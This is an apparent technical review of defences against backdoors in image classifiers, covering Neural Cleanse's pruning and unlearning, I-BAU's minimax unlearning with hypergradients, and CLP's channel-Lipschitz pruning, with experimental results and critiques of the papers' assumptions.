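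On the traffic-sign model (GTSRB), pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. Removing the backdoor takes this much pruning even though 1% of the neurons are enough to activate it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top ones are gone.

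Pruning did more damage to the YouTube Face model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time the ASR reached 1.6%. The second-to-last layer of that model has only 160 neurons, so many of those that carry the backdoor also help to recognise faces. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked much better. In all four BadNets models, it reduced the ASR to below 1% while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points and removing at most 8% of the layer's neurons. But the defender may have to try several layers to find a good one.

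Pruning failed on Trojan Square. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger succeeded on 10.1% of images, but the original trigger still succeeded on 87.3%. The recovered trigger does not activate most of the neurons that the original activates, so pruning largely disabled the wrong ones.

A defender would probably not notice this failure, because they would see the ASR of the only trigger they have fall to about 10% and conclude that the repair had nearly worked. They use the recovered trigger both to choose which neurons to remove and to check the result, so the check provides little evidence about any other trigger. The check was reliable in the traffic-sign model because the ASRs of the recovered and original triggers fell together, but a defender without the original trigger cannot tell whether this has happened in their own model.

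### Unlearning the trigger

Unlearning changes the weights by further training instead of removing whole neurons. The defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean images, much as the attacker did with the original, but keeps the correct labels. If $A$ is the set of stamped images and $B$ the set of unstamped ones, the training minimises

$$\sum_{x\in A} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x', y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in B} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y),$$

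where $x'$ is the image $x$ with the recovered trigger and $y$ is its correct label. Unlike in the search, the trigger stays fixed and the weights change.

Wang and colleagues took a clean 10% sample of each model's training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of it, and trained the model on the sample for one epoch (a single pass). For PubFig, which has only 5,850 training images, they used all of them. For comparison, they also tried stamping the original trigger instead of the recovered one, and training on clean images with no trigger. All the success rates below are for the original trigger.

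| Model | ACC before | ACC after unlearning recovered trigger | ASR before | ASR after unlearning recovered trigger | ASR after unlearning original trigger | ASR after clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% | 97.69% | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% | 92.91% | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% | 97.90% | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
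| PubFig | 95.69% | 97.38% | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 70.80% | 79.20% | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.40% | 78.80% | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Unlearning with the recovered trigger reduced the ASR to 6.7% or less in every model. Unlearning with the original trigger reduced it further on YouTube Face and PubFig, but only by five to seven percentage points.

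The traffic-sign model lost the most accuracy, 3.6 points. It lost 4.5 points when trained on clean images alone, so the loss seems to come from the extra training and not from the trigger. Both Trojan models became more accurate, because the attack had lowered their accuracy from 77.2% and further training on real faces raised it above that level.

Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but Wang and colleagues report that it takes one to two orders of magnitude less than training a new model. They found that the result depended little on the amount of data or the share of stamped images. Unlearning also worked against triggers that were squares of randomly coloured pixels, reducing the ASR to below 4.2% and accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

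### Why clean images were enough for the Trojan models

Training on clean images alone barely affected the BadNets models, whose ASR stayed above 93%, but it largely removed the backdoor from the two Trojan models. Most of the improvement in the Trojan models therefore didn't depend on the recovered trigger. Clean images alone cut Trojan Square's ASR from 99.9% to 10.91%, so that model is not good evidence that unlearning works when the recovered trigger is a poor substitute for the original.

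Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack and BadNets store the backdoor differently. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) first generated a trigger that excited one or a few chosen neurons, then retrained only the layers between those neurons and the output. This strengthened the link from the chosen neurons to the target class and weakened other links to compensate. Wang and colleagues argue that such a backdoor depends on a few key neurons, which a little training on clean data can reset. They say the BadNets attack updates every layer using poisoned data, so undoing it takes much more work.

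This explanation fits five of the six models, but not PubFig. The researchers built PubFig from an existing face recogniser and trained only its last four layers, so the attack could not have spread through the whole network, yet its ASR stayed at 93.3% after training on clean images. A more important difference may be that Liu and colleagues retrained on artificial images generated from the model itself. Training on real faces may have corrected the side effects of that retraining along with the backdoor, which would also explain why accuracy rose.

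One epoch is also a short test of clean training. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that 100 epochs of it brought the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 BadNets networks, but in only one of eight networks in a second setup.

### How much depends on which trigger the search finds

The 2019 Neural Cleanse results come from one recovered trigger per model, so they don't show how much they depended on chance. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) put backdoors into CIFAR-10 networks using 51 different black-and-white patterns of 3×3 pixels. For each network, they recovered a trigger ten times from random starting points, using a simplified search that was given the trigger's size, and unlearned each result separately.

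Afterwards, the ASR of the original trigger ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. Some patterns were easy to remove in every run, while results for others varied widely between runs. Unlearning the original trigger instead left an average ASR of 2.4%, so the training procedure worked well when it had the right pattern.

According to Qiao and colleagues, the variation arises because a network generalises from the trigger it was trained on and responds to a range of patterns, some of which work better than the attacker's own. With a checkerboard trigger, for example, the inverted checkerboard also worked, as did patterns partway between the two. The search returns only one pattern from this range, and unlearning it may leave the original trigger working.

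To fix this, they trained a small network that generates many different working triggers, and unlearned a fresh batch of them at each training step. The highest ASR was then 5.9%. This supports unlearning, but shows that a single recovered trigger is a weak basis for it.

### Several triggers for one class

An attacker can also plant several triggers. In the traffic-sign model with nine white squares, every square had an ASR above 90%. One run finds only one of them, so Wang and colleagues repeated detection and unlearning on the repaired model. After three rounds, all nine had an ASR below 5%. The same approach brought every trigger's ASR below 1% on MNIST, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

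Three rounds were enough for nine triggers, so unlearning one square must have weakened others as well. This is plausible because the squares differed only in position. Nine triggers with nothing in common might need more rounds, and the defender does not know how many triggers there are. A defender would naturally stop when the detector no longer flags anything, but other triggers may still work. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened after similar repairs.

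### What the repair inherits from detection

All three repairs depend on both the search and the outlier test. Wrongly flagging a class does little harm. Unlearning the triggers of wrongly flagged classes in YouTube Face and Trojan Square lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Missing the target class is much worse, because the defender then has no trigger to unlearn.

A defender can avoid relying on the outlier test by unlearning the recovered triggers for all classes. Wang and colleagues tried this on a traffic-sign model in which all 43 classes were targets, each with its own trigger, and the average ASR fell to 2.83%. They do not report clean accuracy after the repair. The method also still depends on the trigger search, and in an all-to-all attack there is no small trigger that makes the model assign images from all the other classes to a single class.

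Zeng and colleagues later tested Neural Cleanse's repair on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images, and it worked largely where the assumptions behind detection held. The ASR fell from 98.28% to 8.76% for a white square, about the level of random guessing in their tests. It fell only to 33.96% for a blended picture of Hello Kitty and 46.88% for the Smooth trigger, both of which spread across the image. For the all-to-all attack, it fell only from 85.02% to 82.88%.

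In the seven-target attack on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found no trigger to unlearn. On the traffic signs, where seven targets are a much smaller share of the classes, the average ASR dropped from 99.37% to 10.87%. But clean accuracy also dropped, from 97.18% to 68.72%, and the blended trigger still worked on 46.89% of images.

The repair also needs enough clean images for the search. On CIFAR-10 with the Trojan watermark as the trigger, Zeng and colleagues reduced the ASR to 6.53% with 2,500 clean images and 25.66% with 500. With 100 images, the ASR stayed at 99.92% and clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so the procedure seems to have barely changed the model.

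## I-BAU: removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target

I-BAU does not need to identify a target class. It alternates between searching for one damaging perturbation and training the model to withstand it. Neural Cleanse must search for a trigger class by class before unlearning it, and its outlier test must normally flag the right class.

### One perturbation for all images

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ for the defender's clean images and their correct labels. The perturbation $\delta$ is an array of the same size as an image, and I-BAU adds the same $\delta$ to every image. The average loss on the correct labels is then

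$$H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\,\theta),$$

and Zeng and colleagues look for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C_\delta} H(\delta,\theta).$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep that damage small. A planted trigger is a strong candidate for $\delta$ because this single pattern makes the model misclassify nearly every image.

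The bound $C_\delta$ limits the L2 norm of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Zeng and colleagues set it to 10 in their main tests. For a 32×32 colour image with values between 0 and 1, this is enough to change every value by 0.18, or to turn about 33 pixels from black to white.

I-BAU raises the loss on the correct labels, so one search covers every possible target. Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each class because it lowers the loss for a chosen one. I-BAU also covers all-to-all attacks, because their triggers make almost every prediction wrong, which raises $H$.

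Zeng and colleagues regard Neural Cleanse's repair as a special case of their minimax problem in which finding a trigger and changing the weights are treated separately. I-BAU instead repeats the search after every change to the weights, so it can find a second trigger once the first has stopped working. However, it doesn't tell the defender whether the model has a backdoor, and later tests found that it can reduce the accuracy of a model that has none.

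### How this differs from adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network resistant to adversarial examples. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, every image has its own perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta).$$

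The maximum is now inside the sum. A model that withstands every set of separate perturbations also withstands any shared perturbation of the same size, because a shared perturbation is the case where all the $\delta_i$ are equal. Ordinary adversarial training would therefore solve I-BAU's problem if it worked for perturbations as large as a trigger.

In practice, training a network to resist a separate perturbation for each image is stricter than necessary and lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with training against a single shared perturbation on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of its 256 levels. An ordinary network scored 95.2% on clean images and 9.2% on images with a shared perturbation. Training with separate perturbations changed these scores to 87.25% and 86.1%, while training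 with a shared perturbation changed them to 93.5% and 91.8% and ran much faster. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, far below I-BAU's bound of 10.

Shafahi and colleagues wrote down the same minimax problem three years before I-BAU, but for training robust models rather than removing backdoors. They noticed that because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a perturbation that makes the model extremely wrong about one image can raise the average loss more than one that fools many images. They capped the loss on each image to prevent this, but I-BAU's objective has no cap.

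### The trouble with simply alternating

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a damaging $\delta$ and training the model on images perturbed by it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 network with a white-square backdoor, using an existing algorithm for universal perturbations to find $\delta$. The ASR varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. One reason is that the algorithm builds $\delta$ by adding up perturbations made for individual images, which can cancel each other out.

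Zeng and colleagues also object to how the weights are updated. Training on perturbed images treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the most damaging $\delta$ changes with the weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem. Under the theorem, if $\delta^*$ maximises $H$ for the current weights, the gradient of the maximum is just $\nabla_\theta H(\delta^*,\theta)$, so the movement of $\delta^*$ can be ignored. Zeng and colleagues argue that the theorem requires a convex loss and an exact maximum, and that neither condition holds for neural networks.

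The objection about convexity is too strong, because not every version of the theorem requires it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version that requires the loss to be convex in the weights, the outer variable, but Mądry and colleagues use a version for continuously differentiable functions. The need for an exact maximum is a more serious problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the outer gradient can be misleading when the inner solution is far from optimal, and notes that people usually stop the inner search early.

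Even so, alternating can work. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks violate the theorem's conditions, but their training still consistently reduced the adversarial loss. Shafahi and colleagues used only one step on $\delta$ for each weight update.

### Correcting for an unfinished search

I-BAU's answer is to include the movement of $\delta$ in the weight update. Write $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$ has two parts:

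$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{J^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)}_{\text{indirect}}, \qquad J = \frac{d\delta(\theta)}{d\theta}.$$

The sum is called the hypergradient. The matrix $J$, called the response Jacobian, describes how $\delta(\theta)$ shifts when the weights change slightly. Ordinary backpropagation gives $\nabla_\theta H$ and $\nabla_\delta H$, but $J$ is harder to compute.

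To find $J$, I-BAU starts from a condition that a finished search would satisfy. At a maximum inside the norm bound, $\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$. When the weights change, the maximum moves in such a way that this gradient stays zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\; J + \nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H.$$

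This follows from the implicit function theorem, which requires the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ (the Hessian) to be invertible. I-BAU uses the formula even when the search stops before reaching a maximum. Zeng and colleagues justify this by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate an inaccurate Hessian.

One round of I-BAU has four steps:

1. Start with $\delta=0$.
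2. Move $\delta$ repeatedly in the direction that raises $H$, shrinking it back to norm $C_\delta$ whenever it exceeds the bound.
3. Compute the direct and indirect terms at the resulting $\delta$.
4. Move the weights a small step against the sum of the two terms.

A toy example with single numbers in place of images and weights shows what the indirect term does. Let $H(\delta,\theta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ and $\theta=2$. For a fixed $\theta$, $H$ is largest at $\delta=\theta$, where it equals $\theta^2/2$, so the true gradient of the maximum with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta$, or 2. Suppose the search stops at $\delta=1$, halfway to the maximum at $\delta=2$.

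The direct term is $\partial H/\partial\theta=\delta=1$, only half the true gradient. For the indirect term, $\partial H/\partial\delta=\theta-\delta=1$, the second derivative in $\delta$ is $-1$, and the mixed derivative is 1. This gives $J=-(-1)^{-1}\times 1=1$, so the indirect term is $1\times1=1$. The two terms add up to 2, the true gradient. (The pseudocode in the first version of the paper has the opposite sign on the indirect term, which would give 0 here.)

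The answer is exact because this $H$ has the same curvature everywhere. In general, the formula uses the local curvature to estimate where the maximum lies and what the direct gradient would be there. In the toy case, it correctly places the maximum at $\delta=2$. For a deep network, the estimate may be poor.

The indirect term matters only when the search is unfinished. If the search had reached $\delta=2$, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ would be zero, so the indirect term would vanish whatever the value of $J$. The gradient would then equal the direct term, 2, consistent with Danskin's theorem.

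### When the perturbation reaches its bound

At a maximum on the edge of the allowed region, however, the gradient $\nabla_\delta H$ need not be zero, because a larger perturbation might do more damage.

Suppose the toy case limits $\delta$ to at most 1. Then $\delta=1$ is the exact maximum rather than an unfinished solution. The value there is $\theta-1/2$, so the true gradient is 1. The direct term already gives 1, but the formula adds another 1, so its result is twice the true gradient.

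Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, when they derived a similar two-part gradient for ordinary adversarial training. They limit each pixel value separately, and their formula removes the correction for any value that has reached its limit. I-BAU shrinks $\delta$ back to the bound but keeps the formula for an interior maximum. This error is probably common, because a larger perturbation usually does more damage, so the search tends to push $\delta$ to the bound.

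### Avoiding the large matrices

For CIFAR-10, $\delta$ has 3,072 entries, so the Hessian has about 9.4 million. The matrix of mixed derivatives has 3,072 entries for every weight in the network. I-BAU avoids computing either matrix in full. It looks for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\; v = \nabla_\delta H$$

and gets the indirect term as $-(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H)^{\top}v$. An iterative solver starts with a rough $v$ and improves it, and each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector. The automatic differentiation built into deep-learning software can compute that product without building the matrix.

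In *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020) analyse two such solvers, the fixed-point method and the conjugate gradient method, and find that conjugate gradient converges faster. Zeng and colleagues use five solver steps. In the toy case, with a step size of 0.5, the fixed-point method's estimate of the indirect term is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three and 0.97 after five.

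I-BAU needs only the last $\delta$ from the inner search, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the search. Differentiating through the whole search would normally require storing every intermediate $\delta$.

The Hessian may also be close to zero, in which case its exact inverse would be enormous or would not exist. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note that such networks are roughly piecewise linear in their inputs, so they set this part of the Hessian to zero in their own method. They found the approximation reasonable for other networks too.

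Stopping the solver early keeps the correction finite. If the Hessian were exactly zero, each fixed-point step would add another copy of $\nabla_\delta H$ to $v$. The indirect term would then be proportional to the weight gradient of $\lVert\nabla_\delta H\rVert^2$, so the update would also make the loss less sensitive to further changes in $\delta$. This may well help against backdoors, but it would no longer be the correction given by the implicit function theorem.

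### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zeng and colleagues adapt a result by Grazzi and colleagues to bound the error in the hypergradient. After $t$ steps the error is at most

$$\left(c_1 + c_2\,\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\right)\rho(t) + c_3\,q^t,$$

where $\rho(t)$ measures how far $\delta$ still is from the solution of the inner problem, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on how quickly the loss and its derivatives can change. At the best step size, $q=(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature of $H$ to the smallest. If $\kappa=10$, five steps reduce $q^t$ to 0.37. If $\kappa=100$, they reduce it only to 0.90.

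The theorem assumes that $H$ is strongly convex in $\delta$, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. This suits the problem Grazzi and colleagues studied, where the inner step is a minimisation. I-BAU's inner step is a maximisation, so $H$ would have to curve downwards instead, as it does in the toy case, and the argument works with that change.

A deep network need not satisfy either condition. Mądry and colleagues call the inner problem of adversarial training highly non-concave. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct maxima. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that most recent work on nested optimisation problems still assumes a strongly convex inner problem. When there are several maxima, a small change in the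 weights can make the search end at a different one, and the response Jacobian does not describe that jump.

The maxima that Mądry and colleagues found had very similar loss values, so for ordinary adversarial training it hardly matters which one the search reaches. It could matter more when removing a backdoor, because the search may reach a damaging pattern unrelated to the trigger, and training against that pattern may leave the trigger working.

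### Whether the repair carries over to new images

Two further theorems concern images outside the defender's clean set. For a linear classifier, the probability of misclassifying a new image with the perturbation is, with confidence $1-\xi$, at most

$$\hat R_\gamma + \frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C_\delta)}{\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of perturbed clean images that the model misclassifies, or classifies correctly by a margin of less than $\gamma$, $C_\theta$ bounds the size of the weights, and $\chi$ bounds the norm of an image. The corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the second term, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A shared perturbation is easier to learn from because the defender has to consider only one $\delta$ for all the images instead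 of one for each.

The bound is weak for very small clean sets. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 5 percentage points with 5,000 images and 37 points with 100.

Zeng and colleagues also give a bound for deep networks, and conclude from it that more clean images make the repair generalise better. The bound is divided by the number of clean images, $n$, but two factors in the numerator each grow roughly with $\sqrt n$, one of them inside a constant for the first layer. Together they cancel the division, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

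The experiments support the conclusion better than the theorem does. On CIFAR-10 with the Trojan watermark as the trigger, the gap between training error and test error after the repair was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. The gap was also smaller in networks with wider layers, which Zeng and colleagues say agrees with the theorem. But the theorem's bound increases with width, and they compared only three networks, which differ in much more than width.

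### Results on CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, using a small convolutional network and poisoning 20% of the training images. They gave the defender 5,000 clean images from the test set and measured the results on the rest. The triggers included two that are hard to see, an ℓ0 trigger that changes only a few pixels and an ℓ2 trigger that changes the image by a limited L2 norm.

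| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | ACC / ASR before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 84.94% / 98.28% | 83.42% / 8.76% | 83.35% / 12.30% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 84.82% / 99.78% | 83.08% / 33.96% | 82.30% / 12.96% |
| ℓ0 invisible | 85.36% / 100% | 83.02% / 8.78% | 84.08% / 9.54% |
| ℓ2 invisible | 85.26% / 100% | 80.68% / 8.08% | 83.48% / 7.48% |
| Smooth | 85.34% / 99.24% | 83.72% / 46.88% | 83.46% / 18.30% |
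| Trojan square | 84.76% / 99.66% | 81.30% / 8.02% | 83.18% / 9.82% |
| Trojan watermark | 84.92% / 99.96% | 81.76% / 6.02% | 83.58% / 3.42% |
| White square, all-to-all | 86.38% / 85.02% | 85.38% / 82.88% | 80.34% / 10.46% |

For five of the eight attacks, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse leave ASRs within four points of each other and close to the 10% expected from random guessing. I-BAU does much better on the blended, Smooth and all-to-all attacks, which violate Neural Cleanse's assumptions of a small trigger and few target classes. I-BAU's highest ASR is 18.30%, for Smooth. Fine-pruning, which prunes neurons and then retrains on clean images, reduces the ASR for Smooth to 9.44% but leaves it above 66% for every other attack.

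Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to fall as I-BAU runs for more rounds, so for these figures Zeng and colleagues report its ASR at the point where its accuracy had dropped about as far as that of the most effective competing method, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. For the white square, that method was TABOR, another trigger-inversion defence, with an accuracy of 83.78%. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it doesn't tell a defender, who cannot measure the ASR, when to stop.

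The number of rounds needed also varied a lot. One round was usually enough for a single trigger with a single target, but the seven-target attack on CIFAR-10 took more than 200. Zeng and colleagues found that the same experiments took more rounds on other graphics card models.

Over repeated runs, I-BAU reduced the ASR faster and more steadily than simple alternation did, and kept slightly more accuracy. But besides adding the indirect term, I-BAU replaces the old universal-perturbation algorithm with gradient ascent on the average loss, much as Shafahi and colleagues had done. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from the better search, the indirect term, or both.

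### Traffic signs and several targets

Accuracy on the traffic signs barely depended on how long I-BAU ran, so Zeng and colleagues used 100 rounds. For the seven single-target attacks, the attack success rate fell from above 99% to between 0.22% and 5.11%. For the all-to-all attack, it fell from 95.42% to 0.04%. Clean accuracy rose in all eight cases, probably because I-BAU trained the model on 5,000 new images.

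These tests use TABOR in place of Neural Cleanse. TABOR did about as well as I-BAU on most triggers, but left an attack success rate of 33.32% for the blended trigger and 47.07% for the all-to-all attack.

In the seven-target attack, each of the seven triggers leads to a different class.

| Seven-target attack | ACC / average ASR before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.96% / 98.37% | no trigger found | 77.44% / 12.96% |
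| Traffic signs | 97.18% / 99.37% | 68.72% / 10.87% | 99.09% / 4.18% |

On CIFAR-10, I-BAU lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, and the triggers still worked on 7% to 19% of images, depending on the trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes the model guided by a second fine-tuned copy, did about equally well, with an accuracy of 77.38% and an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10.93%.

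However, NAD's accuracy on the traffic signs dropped to 10.83%. By default, NAD randomly flips the training images, which can change the meaning of a traffic sign. I-BAU needed no change of settings between the two datasets, but much of its lead over NAD on traffic signs is due to NAD's unsuitable default.

### Fewer clean images and fewer poisoned ones

Zeng and colleagues then tested I-BAU with fewer clean images on the CIFAR-10 model with the Trojan watermark. After I-BAU, the ASR was 6.96% with 2,500 images, 5.20% with 500 and 4.00% with 100. Accuracy fell from 84.92% to 82.21%, 80.07% and 76.9% respectively. Neural Cleanse had left the backdoor intact with 100 images.

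Having less data therefore reduced accuracy but did not weaken backdoor removal. DeepInspect, which trains a separate network to generate triggers, reached an even lower ASR of 1.12% with 100 images, but its accuracy was only 69.51%.

The test may overstate how well I-BAU works, since it used only the Trojan watermark. Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than others, because the attacker optimised them. A blended or Smooth trigger would have been a harder test with 100 images.

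Further tests with the same trigger varied the share of poisoned training data. With 5% poisoned, I-BAU left an ASR of 9.78% and Neural Cleanse left 5.58%. With 0.5% poisoned, I-BAU left 13.08% and Neural Cleanse left 12.9%. Neither method depended much on the heavy poisoning used in the main tests, and I-BAU had no advantage over Neural Cleanse in these tests.

Zeng and colleagues also used the Trojan watermark to test the norm bound. The watermark's L2 norm on the traffic signs was 8.74, and I-BAU worked well when the bound was larger than that. Larger bounds did little harm to clean accuracy, so they recommend a generous one. This advice is useful because a defender doesn't know the trigger's size, but the evidence comes from one trigger on one dataset.

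### Running time

I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on the traffic signs to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%. Neural Cleanse took 384.92 and 1,864.96 seconds, or about 56 and 238 times as long. The gap is wider on the traffic signs because Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each of the 43 classes, while I-BAU runs one search per round.

According to the abstract, I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient alternative, but the reported times give smaller ratios. Fine-pruning took 45.33 seconds on CIFAR-10, 6.6 times as long as I-BAU, and NAD took 79.14 seconds on the traffic signs, about 10 times as long. All these times depend on knowing when the ASR has fallen below 20%. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR and would have to run extra rounds to be safe, and attacks with many targets need more rounds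 anyway.

### Warped and input-specific triggers

I-BAU searches for a fixed pattern to add to every image, and such a pattern can't represent a warp or a trigger that differs from image to image. An appendix to the paper reports tests of I-BAU against attacks that use such triggers, again on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ACC / ASR before | ACC / ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| *WaNet* (warp) | 94.36% / 99.62% | 92.86% / 10.80% |
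| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 87.28% / 99.20% | 86.46% / 9.58% |
| Replacement of the whole image | 83.82% / 100% | 82.12% / 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 73.41% / 89.00% | 84.06% / 0.23% |

Zeng and colleagues used a backdoored model released by the attack's inventors for *WaNet*, and followed Nguyen and Tran's published code for the input-aware attack. I-BAU reduced both attacks' success rates to about the level of random guessing and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

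The replacement attack swaps the entire picture for one image of Hello Kitty. Every triggered input is therefore identical, so the ASR can only be 0% or 100%, and this result amounts to a single test case.

In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker disguises the poisoned training images with faint adversarial noise. With its original settings, the attack had an ASR of only 18.30%, so Zeng and colleagues allowed about three times as much noise to get a working backdoor. I-BAU then reduced the ASR to 11.10% after 20 rounds and 0.23% after 90.

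In these tests, the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 0.1 for the replacement attack and 0.0001 for *WaNet*. The example in the published *I-BAU* code (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a learning rate of 0.001 and three rounds. A real defender would have to choose these settings without being able to test them against the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues leave the theory behind these results to future work. One possible explanation is that some fixed pattern can excite the same internal features as a warp. Training against that pattern would then weaken the link between those features and the target class, even though no fixed pattern looks like a warp.

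## CLP: pruning oversensitive channels without data

CLP needs only the network's weights, whereas Neural Cleanse and I-BAU also need clean images. Zheng and colleagues observed that a small trigger can completely change a backdoored network's output, so some part of the network must react very strongly to a small change in the input. CLP searches the channels of each layer for that part. It uses no classes or labels, so a defender can also run it on an encoder.

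### Bounding a channel's sensitivity

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter responds to one kind of local pattern, such as an edge, and outputs a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly. A channel is one filter together with its feature map. Each convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the network used in most of the CLP experiments, has 64 to 512 channels.

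The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 \qquad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the largest factor by which $g$ can magnify a change in its input. For $g(x)=3x$ it is 3. For a ReLU unit it is 1, because setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart.

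A linear layer computes $Wx+b$. The bias $b$ drops out when one output is subtracted from another, so the Lipschitz constant depends only on $W$. It equals the spectral norm

$$\sigma(W)=\max_{z\neq 0}\frac{\lVert Wz\rVert_2}{\lVert z\rVert_2},$$

the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone has a spectral norm of 3.

When one layer feeds another, their Lipschitz constants multiply to give an upper limit. If one layer can triple a change and the next can double it, the two together can magnify it at most six times. Now let $F_k^{(l)}$ be the function from the image to channel $k$ of layer $l$, and let $w_k$ be the row of weights that computes this channel. With ReLU units between the layers,

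$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k\rVert_2 \,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Zheng and colleagues call the left-hand side the channel Lipschitz constant and the right-hand side its upper bound (UCLC). In a convolutional layer, each channel has a matrix of weights instead of a single row, and the spectral norm of that matrix replaces $\lVert w_k\rVert_2$.

The product covers only the earlier layers, so it is the same for every channel in layer $l$. If the product is 500 and two channels have norms of 1 and 3, their bounds are 500 and 1,500, and the second would still be three times the first with any other product. The product also scales the layer's mean and standard deviation equally, so it does not affect how many standard deviations a channel lies above the mean. CLP therefore skips the product and compares the norms within each layer. ResNet-18 has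 skip connections, so it is not a simple chain of layers, but this still works because all channels in a layer receive the same input.

However, the product cancels only from the bounds, so CLP can rank channels in the wrong order of true sensitivity. Suppose the first layer triples coordinate 1 and leaves coordinate 2 unchanged. In the second layer, channel A doubles coordinate 2 and channel B copies coordinate 1. A change in the network's input can grow by a factor of 2 at A and 3 at B, so B is more sensitive. But the norms of their own weights are 2 for A and 1 for B, so CLP ranks A higher. The bound is calculated as if every channel received the coordinate that the first layer magnifies most, but A receives only coordinate 2.

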